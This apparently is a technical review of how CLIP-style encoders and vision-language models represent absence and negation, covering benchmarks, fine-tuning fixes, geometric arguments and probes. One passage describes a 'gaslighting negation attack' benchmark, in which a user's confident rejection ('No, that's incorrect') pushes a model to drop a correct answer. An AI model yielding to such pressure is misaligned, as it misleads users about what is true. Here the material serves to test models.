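# How multimodal and language models represent absence, and when they deny what is there

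## Presence, absence and the two ways of being wrong

Research on absence in AI models covers how they process words such as "no" and "without", and how they answer when someone asks about an object that an image or a text does not contain. A model can err either by affirming something that is missing or by denying something that is present. The subject matters in practice because engineers now try such models on inspection work. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a paper on hazard detection at construction sites, lists trials in which models inspect protective equipment and site conditions or monitor work at height.

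Suppose an inspector photographs a power press and asks a model, "Is there a guard on this machine?" A guard keeps the operator's body out of the danger zone while the machine runs. US law usually requires one on power presses, according to *General requirements for all machines* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal code. The model can affirm or deny the guard whether or not the press has one, which gives four possible outcomes.

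| | The model answers that there is a guard | The model answers that there is no guard |
|---|---|---|
| The press has a guard | Correct yes | False negation |
| The press has no guard | False affirmation | Correct no |

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) use these names for the two errors in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) call them fabrication and omission in *Two Causes, Not One*. In their example of fabrication, a model asked about a sink answers yes, though the photograph shows a toilet and no sink. In their example of omission, the model answers that there is no spoon in a photograph of a person holding one. Si and colleagues count both errors as "object hallucination", a phrase that much of the literature uses only for false affirmations.

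The type of error depends on what the answer claims, whatever word it starts with. If the inspector asks "Is the guard missing?" and the model wrongly answers "yes", that is a false negation, because the answer denies a guard that is there. Which type of error is more harmful depends on the object. A false affirmation of a guard leaves an operator exposed, while a false negation only sends someone to check a safe machine. For a crack in a weld, the false negation is more harmful. Overall accuracy does not show which type of error a model makes. A model that affirms everything, for example, never commits a false negation. Researchers therefore also report sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a model separates present from absent cases, and criterion (c), which measures how far it leans towards one answer.

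All four outcomes concern the model's own answer to the photograph, but the falsehood can also come from the user. Suppose the model correctly reports a guard and the inspector replies that there is none. Such a reply is a user denial, which some papers call gaslighting. *Benchmarking Gaslighting Negation Attacks Against Reasoning Models* (2025) tests models' responses to user denial only on questions they first answered correctly, using a confident rejection such as "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." If the model in the press example now drops the guard from its answer, the new answer looks the same as a false negation. But the model had already identified the guard in the same photograph, so a failure to pick it out cannot fully explain the change.

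### Why "no" takes more than "yes"

One clear view of a guard is enough to show that the press has one, but not seeing a guard is much weaker evidence that it has none. The US rule requires guards to be fixed to the machine where possible and otherwise secured elsewhere, so the guard may be outside the frame. The rule also allows electronic safety devices and two-hand tripping devices (controls that occupy both of the operator's hands), neither of which looks like a barrier. To conclude that the press has no guard, the inspector has to know what a guard could look like here and that the photograph would have shown it.

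Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, extends this to minds in general, arguing that to represent something as absent, one must know that one would know if it were present. In Mazor's example, a shopper looking for a durian, a strong-smelling fruit, smells nothing and suspects a blocked nose. The shopper sniffs a mandarin, finds that the nose works and concludes that the shop has no durians. Sniffing the mandarin gave the shopper information about their own sense of smell, not about the shop's stock. The closed-world assumption in logic is related. It treats a statement as false if no proof of it is found, on the understanding that a proof would have been found if there were one.

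Suppose a viewer reports a guard in 80% of the machine photographs that contain one and in 1% of those that do not. A report of a guard then multiplies the odds that one is there by 80 (0.80 / 0.01), while a report of no guard multiplies the odds that none is there by only about 5 (0.99 / 0.20). The final probability of absence also depends on the base rate, the share of machines that have a guard. For "no guard" to count as strongly as "guard", the viewer would have to catch almost 99% of guards. The asymmetry arises because this viewer misses guards more often than it reports guards that are not there, and it would reverse in a viewer with the opposite habit.

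Psychologists have a simple model of detection, the high-threshold model, in which the asymmetry is built in. Let *d* be the probability of detecting a thing that is there, and *g* the probability of answering "yes" after detecting nothing. Then

P(yes | present) = *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*

P(yes | absent) = *g*

When the thing is absent, *d* has no effect, so whether the observer answers correctly depends only on *g*, a policy about what to answer when there is no signal. Most psychologists have since moved to models with graded evidence, but Mazor argues that a similar asymmetry appears in those models too. The high-threshold model fits AI systems only loosely because it assumes that observers never detect a missing thing, whereas an AI system can mistake a toilet for a sink and so detect a sink that isn't there.

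The philosopher Anna Farennikova, whose view Mazor discusses, holds that people perceive absence directly rather than infer it, through a clash between what they expect and what they see. If you return to your café table and your laptop is gone, you seem to notice this without any reasoning. Mazor replies with a variant in which a waiter is standing in front of part of the table. You still don't see the laptop you expected, but you wouldn't conclude that it is gone, because you know the waiter may be blocking your view. This seems a strong reply, and it also applies to photographs. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) applied the same condition in *SafeSceneReason* when they labelled images for a test of industrial-safety reasoning. They mark a piece of protective equipment as missing only if the relevant part of the worker's body is visible and the equipment is clearly absent. Otherwise they label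 it "unknown", an answer that a yes-or-no question doesn't allow.

### Three kinds of model

CLIP-style encoders take their name from CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pre-training, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a second network turns a text into a vector of the same length. The score for how well they match is the cosine of the angle between the image vector *u* and the text vector *v*:

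cos θ = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, with the pairings as the only supervision. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), training takes a batch of *N* pairs and computes a score for each of the *N* × *N* combinations of image and text. Each image has to score higher with its own text than with the other *N* − 1 texts, and each text has to score higher with its own image than with the other images.

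An encoder of this kind cannot answer a question. To use one on the press, the inspector would score the photograph against "a press with a guard" and "a press with no guard" and choose the text with the higher score. Image search instead scores many images against one text. Alhamoud and colleagues give the example of a safety inspector searching for "construction sites with no barriers".

A text-only language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each token enters as a vector, and a stack of layers then revises it. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe it, each layer makes two additions to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vectors *x*:

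*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + feed-forward(*x*′)

Attention moves information between positions in the text. The model multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. How well the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j* determines how much of the value at *j* reaches *i*:

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*ₕ)

Here *d*ₕ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel with different matrices. In "the press has no guard", a head can carry information from "no" to the position of "guard". Without a transfer like this, the vector at "guard" would be the same as in "the press has a guard". The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron responds to some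 pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. These strengths and the intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities, so the gap between two logits gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

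logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable. A change of wording can cut the difference from 5 to 1, which is a large shift towards "no", but "yes" is still the more probable answer.

Multimodal models are language models with separate encoders added for inputs such as images, video and sound. In the usual design, described in *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, and a connector, which can be a single linear map, projects these into the language model's vector space. The resulting visual tokens go before the text tokens, and the text positions can draw on them through attention. The vision encoder is often the image half of a CLIP-style encoder. The text half isn't used, so a multimodal model can inherit what CLIP extracts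 from an image without inheriting how CLIP processes the word "no".

Researchers can read the vectors between input and answer with a probe or the logit lens. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, trained on the model's activations. If it can tell from a middle layer whether photographs outside its training set contain a guard, that layer holds the information in an accessible form. Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not show that the model uses the information. The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies a middle-layer vector by the model's final matrix, as if that layer were the last, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This works only to the extent that middle layers share a vector space with the output. Krojer and colleagues argue that the logit lens understates how much is readable from visual tokens, partly because it can return only single vocabulary items. To find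 out whether a component affects the answer, researchers have to intervene, for instance by setting a group of neurons to zero and checking whether the answer changes.

### What "representing absence" can mean

"Representation of absence" covers at least three things, and there is little reason to expect a model that has one to have the others. Human brains also seem to represent some kinds of absence separately. Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, recorded the brain activity of people who were either looking for a faint pattern in noise or working with numbers that included zero. Decoders, the neuroscience equivalent of probes, could identify both "no pattern" and zero, but a decoder trained on one mostly failed to identify the other. The journal judged the evidence convincing, with some concern that the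 tasks and the decoding method might account for part of the difference.

In the weakest sense, a model represents absence when it has little or no evidence of presence. Nothing in the photograph pushes the model towards "guard", so it answers "no" by default, and no part of the model has to represent the absence. Si and colleagues' spoon example fits this sense. They argue that the model captured the spoon's visual features but assigned them low confidence, and so answered as if the hand were empty. If they are right, an empty hand and a badly recognised spoon can look much the same by the time the model answers.

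A mismatch signal is activity that differs according to whether a word in the prompt has support in the image. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, made pairs of images that differ in one element, such as a meadow in one and a bed in the other, and asked about each image with both words. Some feed-forward neurons respond differently at the word "bed" when the image contains no bed. This signal tracks absence, but only when the prompt names the missing thing. If the prompt doesn't mention a guard, there is no "guard" token where a mismatch could appear. The signal also shares a weakness with Farennikova's clash with expectation, since a guard hidden behind a worker would presumably produce a mismatch too.

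The remaining sense is linguistic and needs no image. It is the representation of a whole negated phrase. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "not gas", which a model could turn into a vector that favours "solid" and "liquid". An inspector who asks for all the photographs of presses without a guard relies on something similar, because the system has to turn "without a guard" into a description that only some photographs fit. A model can form such a representation even when nothing is missing, and can correctly represent the phrase "not a dog" while processing a picture of a dog.

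## Why CLIP-style encoders match "no dog" to pictures of dogs

To find photographs of presses without a guard, a CLIP-style encoder has to place the text "a press without a guard" closer to those photographs than to photographs of guarded presses. Most can't do this reliably because they turn "a dog" and "no dog" into nearly the same vector. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Encoders that match text to sound have it too. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) describes very similar vectors for "dog barking" and "no dog barking".

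### Why training rewards the nouns

Contrastive training, as described earlier, scores every image in a batch of *B* pairs against every caption. Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, writes the loss for the images as

*L*(images) = −(1/*B*) Σᵢ ln [ exp *s*(*I*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp *s*(*I*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) ]

Here *s* is the cosine between the two vectors, multiplied by a learned scale τ. The fraction is the probability that softmax assigns to an image's own caption out of all *B* captions, so the loss is near zero when *s* is much higher for the right caption than for the others. A second loss does the same for each caption across the images, and training lowers the average of the two.

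Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its caption, "a dog on the grass", and 0.10 with each of 999 other captions about things like buses and soup. With τ = 100, the loss for this image is ln(1 + 999 × e⁻²⁰), or about 0.000002. The nouns are enough to identify the caption, so learning what "not" means could hardly lower the loss further. If one of the other captions were "a dog not on the grass", an encoder that ignores "not" would give it 0.30 as well, softmax would split the probability almost evenly between the two dog captions, and the loss would rise to ln 2, or about 0.69. But if only one image in 10,000 appeared in a batch with a negated version of its caption, ignoring "not" would add only about 0.00007 to the average loss.

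Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, note that even very large batches seldom contain both a caption and its negation, partly because people seldom caption a picture "a dog not on the grass". Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in 2.91 million of 414 million captions (0.70%) in LAION-400M, a public dataset used to train several open versions of CLIP. Later papers cite this 0.7% figure, which describes LAION-400M rather than the data used to train OpenAI's original CLIP. The useful share must be smaller still, because many of these negations have nothing to do with the picture, such as a caption telling people who cook spare ribs that they "will NOT fail with this technique".

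An encoder learns little about negation even from a well-matched negated caption. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that photographs matching "a cat without a dog" have no dog in them. Pulling the caption towards these photographs therefore doesn't train the encoder to move it away from dogs. The loss also pushes the caption away from the other images in the batch, but this push is strong only if one of them shows a cat with a dog.

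### What NegBench measured

Alhamoud and colleagues built a benchmark, NegBench, to measure this failure. They started from the object labels of two photograph collections, COCO and VOC2007, the disease labels of the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, and the captions of the video collection MSR-VTT. For each image they listed things that are present and absent things that often appear in similar scenes, such as a fork where someone is making pies at a table. They used templates to turn these lists into sentences and a language model to make most of the sentences sound more natural. They also generated pairs of synthetic images that differ in one object, for example an armadillo with and without a cactus beside it. They report 18 task variations and 79,239 items, although the task sizes they list add up to 79,549.

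In the retrieval task, the encoder searches a collection of images with a query that includes a negation, such as "a beach with no people". Recall@5 is the share of queries for which the labelled image is among the first five results. On COCO, adding negation to the queries cut recall@5 from 54.8% to 48.0% for OpenAI's CLIP, and by 7.6 and 7.7 points for two versions trained on other data. The drops were larger on the synthetic pairs, where NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to tell apart captions that arrange similar words differently, lost 23.0 points and ConCLIP, trained specifically on negation, lost 18.0.

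In the other main task, the encoder has to pick the one true description of an image from four. Each description is affirmative ("This image includes A"), negative ("This image does not include B") or both. Most encoders scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's CLIP scored highest on COCO, at 39%.

Using a larger encoder seems to help a little at most. In the main results, which cover encoders from 86 million to 632 million parameters, larger ones did no better. An appendix table lists different accuracies, with the largest encoder beating the middle one by about 10 points on COCO. Kim, Choi and colleagues later ran the same COCO questions on three sizes of CLIP trained on one dataset and got 24.4%, 25.4% and 30.2%. The largest encoder they tested from SigLIP 2, a newer family, scored 23.9%.

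Alhamoud and colleagues tested medical encoders on two chest X-ray tasks: choosing between two diseases, and deciding whether an image does or does not show lung opacity. Accuracy on the second task was 15.8 points lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH. The CONCH result is weaker evidence because its developers built it for tissue slides, not X-rays.

The average scores hide a much larger gap between questions about affirmations and questions about negations. On VOC2007, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the true description was an affirmation and 3% when it was a negation. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) reran the test in *Negation Through Affirmation* and got 82.6% and 3.3% on VOC2007, and 69.1% and 6.8% on COCO. Choosing at random would give a score of around 25% on the negation questions, so a score of 3% means that CLIP systematically favors wrong answers.

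### How ignoring "not" produces false negations

The wrong answer is usually a false negation. The made-up scores below are for a photograph of a dog with no cat in it, and an encoder that attends almost only to nouns.

| Description | Cosine with the photograph |
|---|---|
| This image does not include a cat. (true) | 0.20 |
| This image includes a cat. | 0.21 |
| This image includes a cat but not a dog. | 0.24 |
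| This image does not include a dog. | 0.27 |

The encoder picks the last description because it mentions a dog and the photograph shows one. If "This image includes a dog" replaces the true description, it might get the highest score, 0.28. The encoder would then get the affirmation item right by a margin of 0.01, despite getting the negation item badly wrong.

Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the encoders often picked sentences that deny an object in the picture. This is partly because of the test's design. About two thirds of the items offer no true affirmation, and in those items a sentence that names the visible object is often a false denial. So affirmation bias makes the encoder favour whichever sentence names what is visible, even if the sentence denies it, but doesn't make it prefer denials in general.

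The same thing happens outside multiple-choice tests. If a safety inspector searches for "construction sites with no barriers" and gets sites with barriers, each result is in effect a false negation. Comparing two opposite prompts only partly solves the problem. Park and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces with two prompts for each of 40 attributes, such as glasses, one affirming the attribute and the other denying it. On average, CLIP matched the photograph to the correct prompt 60.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. So "not" has only a small effect on the vector.

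Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, provide the clearest medical evidence. They tested three models that match chest X-rays to text, with prompts such as "There is no pneumonia". They measured AUC, the probability that an X-ray that fits the prompt outscores one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. On the ChestXray14 collection, the model KAD scored 0.788 with affirmative prompts and 0.242 with negated ones. When the prompt denied a disease, an X-ray with the disease outscored one without it about 76% of the time. A model that ignored "no" completely would score 1 − 0.788 = 0.212, close to KAD's result. CARZero, a newer model that compares image and text in more detail than a single cosine allows, scored 0.429, where ignoring "no" would give 0.189. It evidently uses some of the negation but still does worse than guessing.

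The problem is mainly in the text half of the encoder. LLaVA, a multimodal model, combines the image half of CLIP with a language model, and Alhamoud and colleagues found that it did far better than CLIP on the same four-way questions. Pokhrel and colleagues kept both halves of CLIP but gave it no negated text to encode. To score "no dog", their method measures how well the image matches "a photo of a dog" and then reverses the result, so a strong match lowers the score for "no dog". Accuracy on COCO's negation items rose from 6.8% to 68.1%, and to 84.5% when the method also used the objects named in the other options. Pokhrel and colleagues acknowledge that a weak match can also mean the dog is small or hidden.

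### Repair by training data

If CLIP ignores "not" because informative negations are rare in its training data, adding some should fix the problem. In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite the captions of 228,246 images so that each negated something in the picture. "A woman walks her dog on the beach" became "A woman walks on the beach without her dog". Plain CLIP scored the true caption higher than the negated one 66.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The team then fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder with the negated captions in every batch as extra wrong answers, which supplies the contrast that ordinary batches lack. They also added an image that roughly fits each negated caption. Xu measured the resulting model, CoN-CLIP (called ConCLIP in NegBench), at 99.7% on held-out items.

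That figure overstates what CoN-CLIP learned. The negated caption is always wrong in this test, so a system can find the answer from the negation alone, as Park and colleagues observe. CoN-CLIP seems to have learned something close to this shortcut. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences for each of several objects and plotted their vectors. In plain CLIP the two groups overlapped. CoN-CLIP separated them but collapsed the negated sentences towards a single point, whatever the object, so "no dog" and "no car" became almost interchangeable. When Sammani and colleagues used CoN-CLIP to search for a kitchen with no fridge, it returned pictures of a toilet. The added images should have discouraged this collapse, because each negated caption was the right answer for one of them. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of wording in the training captions.

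Park and colleagues instead negated things that were absent from the image. A language model proposed an object that would suit the scene, a multimodal model checked that the image didn't contain it, and the language model worked its absence into the caption. They also drew negations of actions and attributes from questions answered "no" in a question-answering dataset. They trained NegationCLIP on 229,000 image-text pairs. On their own test, NegRefCOCOg, in which an encoder matches a negated phrase to one of two image regions, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 64.1%. On NegBench's four-way COCO questions, however, Kim, Choi and colleagues measured NegationCLIP at 35.9%, no better than OpenAI's CLIP at 39%.

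Training on one kind of negation hardly helps with the other. In Xu's comparison, CoN-CLIP did worse than plain CLIP on NegRefCOCOg (55.2% against 57.7%), and NegationCLIP barely beat plain CLIP on the captions of Singh and colleagues (66.2% against 65.7%). Xu trained Omni-NegCLIP on both kinds, changing only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers and its final projection. It scores 99.6% on the captions, but a system can pass that test without using the image. Its 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg is more informative, and is less than a point above NegationCLIP's score.

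Alhamoud and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, generating about 70 million captions for some 10 million images. Some were ordinary captions with negations, and others were four-way multiple-choice questions. The paper reports the gain on multiple-choice questions as 28% in the abstract but 40% in the introduction. The results tables support the abstract's figure and show no gain of 40 points. NegCLIP's accuracy on COCO rose 27.6 percentage points, from 28.6% to 56.2%, and OpenAI's CLIP gained 15.2 points, from 39.2% to 54.4%.

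The abstract also reports a 10% increase in recall on negated queries, but about two thirds of that gain came from more training on ordinary captions. Fine-tuning on the new captions raised CLIP's recall@5 on COCO from 48.0% to 57.8%, while fine-tuning on the original captions of the same images, with no negations added, raised it to 54.5%.

Pokhrel and colleagues break down the four-way COCO results by type of true description. The last two rows are for the models that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on all their synthetic data.

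| Encoder | Affirmation | Both | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% |
| CoN-CLIP | 15.6% | 25.3% | 32.9% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 73.1% | 54.7% | 33.2% |
| NegCLIP, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 60.1% | 25.9% |

Even after training on 70 million synthetic captions, the encoders score only at or slightly above chance on the negation items. The training mostly removed their systematic preference for false denials, and did much less to improve their ability to distinguish true denials from false ones.

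Changing the training objective may matter more than adding captions. Kim and Lee argue that ordinary contrastive fine-tuning suits X-rays badly because most patients lack most diseases, so a sentence such as "no evidence of disease" fits too many images for matching it to teach a model much. Their method, Bi-MCQ, replaces the contrastive loss with multiple-choice questions in which affirmative and negated statements are competing answers. CARZero's AUC with negated prompts rose from 0.429 to 0.836 on ChestXray14, and from 0.393 to 0.811 on PadChest, a collection it hadn't trained on. The other two models stayed near chance on PadChest, but they were already near chance there with affirmative prompts. Bi-MCQ also uses attention to compare the image with individual words, so its success doesn't show that a single cosine similarity could do as well.

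Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *HANCLIP*, used only 20,000 training examples. Some of their captions contain a negation that doesn't change the meaning, such as "There is no doubt that" followed by the original caption, so a model can't succeed by treating every "no" as a denial. They report average improvements of more than 17% in negated retrieval but only about 4.4% on multiple-choice questions. Other researchers leave CLIP's weights unchanged and either add a module, such as CLIPGlasses from *Not Just What's There* (2026), or steer CLIP's text vectors along a "negation direction". One published argument is that no amount of data could make one shared space handle negation.

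### What retrieval scores hide

Retrieval benchmarks usually label one image per query as correct. This works poorly for negated queries because many images can satisfy them. One NegBench query describes a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight, and COCO contains several such kitchens. If an encoder returns a matching kitchen other than the labeled one, the benchmark counts it as an error.

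Sammani and colleagues rescored the search results with a multimodal model as judge. The judge checked first whether the returned image fit the rest of the query and then whether the negated object was absent. With the largest judge, the top result passed both checks for 40.3% of queries with plain CLIP, 41.6% with CoN-CLIP, 43.8% with the CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned, and 53.1% with NegCLIP. NegCLIP's results also passed the first check more often (62.0% against 47.2% for plain CLIP). Among the results that passed the first check, the negated object was absent in 86% of cases for NegCLIP (53.1 / 62.0), 85% for plain CLIP (40.3 / 47.2), and 88% for the other two. By this calculation, NegCLIP is better at search in general but no better at negation. The judge can also misjudge images.

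An encoder that mostly ignores "no" can still reach a rate of 85%, because most pictures that fit the rest of a query don't contain the negated object anyway. Kim, Choi and colleagues make the same criticism of standard image collections, where ignoring the negation barely lowers an encoder's score. The shortage of confusing images makes encoders look better at negation than they are, although unlabelled valid matches have the opposite effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues therefore built COCO-Confusion, in which every search includes images that contain both the wanted and the unwanted object. For the query "a car is present but no traffic light", the first five results from the largest SigLIP 2 encoder in their tests all contained traffic lights. The nine encoders they tested scored between 61 and 63 on average precision, and the larger ones did no better.

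Sammani and colleagues also tried ten queries about unusual scenes, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", with ten valid images for each. Plain CLIP put a valid image first for six of the ten queries, NegCLIP and the fine-tuned CLIP for five each, and CoN-CLIP for none. Sammani and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning on synthetic negations makes encoders less robust, but the one-query difference between plain CLIP and either NegCLIP or the fine-tuned CLIP is too small to show that.

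## Whether a shared embedding space can represent negation

Fine-tuning on millions of negated captions left CLIP-style encoders close to chance on purely negative descriptions. Better captions might help, or a system that turns each text into one vector may be unable to represent "no dog" whatever data it is trained on. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the limit is geometric, and set out to prove that no CLIP-style embedding space can both match images to basic descriptions and handle negation, however good its encoders are. They make the same claim about spatial relations and about attribute binding, which means keeping track of which colour or size belongs to which object.

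### The argument from geometry

Kang and colleagues reason about a simplified world of *M* objects that exclude one another, each with one representative image and one text. All vectors have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Let *i*(x) be the vector for the image of x, *t*(x) the vector for the text "x", and *t*(¬x) the vector for "not x". Negation then has to satisfy three conditions for any two different objects x and y:

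Opposition between texts: *t*(x) · *t*(¬x) < *t*(y) · *t*(¬x)

Opposition to the image: *i*(x) · *t*(¬x) < *i*(x) · *t*(y)

Overlap: *t*(x) · *t*(y) < *t*(¬x) · *t*(¬y)

The two opposition conditions keep "not dog" away from the text "dog" and from the picture of a dog. Under the overlap condition, "not dog" and "not cat" must be more similar to each other than "dog" and "cat" are. Kang and colleagues reason that "not dog" and "not cat" are both true of the other *M* − 2 objects, while nothing is both a dog and a cat. They call their version of negation "very relaxed" because a strict version would give "not dog" a cosine near 1 with every image without a dog.

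To find the place for "not x", they look for the vector that is as similar as possible to the images of all the other objects and as dissimilar as possible to the image of x. It maximises

Σ(v ≠ x) *t*(¬x) · *i*(v) − *t*(¬x) · *i*(x) = *t*(¬x) · [Σ(all v) *i*(v) − 2*i*(x)]

The result depends on the sum inside the brackets. Kang and colleagues argue that all pairs of objects should be equally similar, and they arrange the objects as a regular simplex, the shape that continues the series from equilateral triangle to tetrahedron. The vectors of a simplex point evenly in all directions and add up to zero. Only −2*i*(x) is left in the brackets, so the best vector for "not x" points exactly opposite x. In an ideal space the text and the image of x share a vector, which gives *t*(¬x) = −*t*(x). The overlap condition then fails because the minus signs cancel:

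*t*(¬x) · *t*(¬y) = (−*t*(x)) · (−*t*(y)) = *t*(x) · *t*(y)

"Not dog" and "not cat" end up exactly as similar as "dog" and "cat", when they should be more similar.

Three objects fit on a circle with "dog" at 0°, "cat" at 120° and "car" at 240°, so that every pair has a cosine of −0.5. Each negation lies opposite its object, so "not dog" is at 180° and "not cat" is at 300°. Both negations are true of a car, but they are 120° apart and have a cosine of −0.5. "Not dog" is closer to "cat" (60° away, cosine 0.5) than to "not cat".

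### What image search needs

The overlap condition compares one text with another, whereas image search compares a text with images. These are the search scores on the same circle:

| Query | Dog (0°) | Cat (120°) | Car (240°) | Dog and cat (60°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not dog" | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "not cat" | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last column uses the same paper's result that the vector for a picture of two objects lies midway between the vectors for each. For the query "not dog", every picture without a dog scores higher than every picture with one. This is true for any number of objects, as long as no picture contains all of them. So a search engine could violate the overlap condition and still rank images perfectly for "not dog". The condition matters more for a system that compares texts, such as one that groups similar queries.

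The argument also doesn't show that the three conditions are incompatible. All three hold if the three objects stay on the circle and each negation is tilted 45° out of the plane, towards the same side. "Not dog" and "not cat" then share a component, which raises their cosine from −0.5 to 0.25. This is well above the −0.5 for "dog" and "cat", so the overlap condition holds. "Not dog" has a cosine of −0.71 with both the text and the picture of a dog, which still satisfies the two opposition conditions. The images don't move, so the scores for negated queries all shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. A simplex of *M* objects takes up only *M* − 1 dimensions, and Kang and colleagues assume that the space has at least *M*, so there is always a spare dimension to tilt into. Their proof doesn't cover this solution because they place each negation at the best position for a single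 objective that doesn't include overlap.

An earlier impossibility result, from *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023), uses a much stricter standard. It requires a cosine of exactly 1 between an image and every true description of it, including descriptions built with "and", "or" and "not", and a cosine of exactly −1 between an image and any basic description that is false of it. "A dog or a cat" is true of both a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cat, so the embeddings of both photographs must point in the same direction as that text's embedding, and therefore as each other. Repeating this step puts every image and every description on one ray. But "a dog" is false of the cat photograph, so that description must also lie on the opposite ray, which is a contradiction.

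Much of the trouble comes from "or" and from requiring exact values. On the circle, "a dog or a cat" could sit at 60°, with a cosine of 0.5 to each animal and −1 to the car. This placement fails Brody's test but would work well for search. Brody calls the result a limiting case and leaves open what happens when a true description only needs a cosine close to 1. Kang and colleagues require only that some similarities exceed others, so their result would be far more relevant to real encoders if it held. Brody also suggests trying measures other than cosine similarity, and Le and colleagues have since trained encoders using distances in hyperbolic space, which has more room towards the edge.

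### A negation signal in the text encoder

Even if the geometry of the embedding space allows for negation, the text encoder might lose the information before it produces the embedding. To test this, Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model write a negated version of each in varied wording, and ran both sets through CLIP's text encoder. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negations using the vector at the end-of-text position, which CLIP uses as its summary of the caption. At layer 4, the classifier was right on at least 99% of the test captions for all three sizes of CLIP they tried.

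This agrees with an earlier study of the same encoder, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024), which gave CLIP photographs with pairs of sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the true sentence higher 68.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For the pairs CLIP got clearly right, the study ran the affirmative sentence through the encoder but replaced the activation at one layer and one position with the activation from the negated sentence. It then measured how much of the gap between the two sentences' scores the replacement restored. When the negation was in the false sentence, almost only the position of "no" had an effect up to layer 3. At layer 4 the effect shifted to the last two positions, and from layer 8 it was concentrated in the final one. So information about "no" reaches the end of the sentence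 at about the layer where the probe does so well.

A classifier could reach the probe's 99% accuracy by detecting words such as "no" and "without". "A cat but no dog" and "a dog but no cat" would carry the same label, so the accuracy does not show that the encoder has attached the negation to the right animal. An encoder that detects a negation also may not use it. Quantmeyer and colleagues found that about 8% of attention heads attend noticeably to "no", and that these heads do so in much the same way for pairs CLIP gets right and pairs it gets wrong. For each of these heads, the correlation between the amount of attention and CLIP's score was between -0.2 and 0.2.

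In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used a more demanding kind of probe to test colours in scenes and texts with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. For each type of object, they trained a probe to predict its colour from CLIP's vector, then tested it on combinations of colour and object absent from its training data. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple shapes, the probes were right 100% of the time for texts and 96% for images, where guessing gives 12%. But CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

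CLIP's vectors record which colour goes with which object, but the cosine similarity between image and text vectors hardly reflects it. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the matching considerably by applying one linear map to the text vectors. Kang and colleagues' parallel proof, in which both pairings must share a vector, therefore applies to their ideal space and not to CLIP as it is. Binding probes still need a control, because they reached 85% for texts and 66% for images even on encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues had trained to register colours without tying them to objects.

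The equivalent probe for negation would identify which object is denied in captions that affirm one object and deny another, using object pairs it wasn't trained on. Sammani and colleagues' classifier assigns one label to the whole caption, so their 99% result doesn't show whether a probe could do this.

### Steering towards negation

Sammani and colleagues next used the classifier to change CLIP's behaviour. The classifier's weights form a vector *w* that points from affirmative captions towards negated ones. When a query contains a negation, they replace the activation *h* at the end-of-text position in every layer with

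*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + α|*h*| *w*/|*w*|

The factor |*h*| gives the added vector the same length as *h*, and α sets how much of it to mix in. The best value of α was 0.13, apparently chosen by accuracy on the same queries used for the reported results. Larger values distorted the rest of the query.

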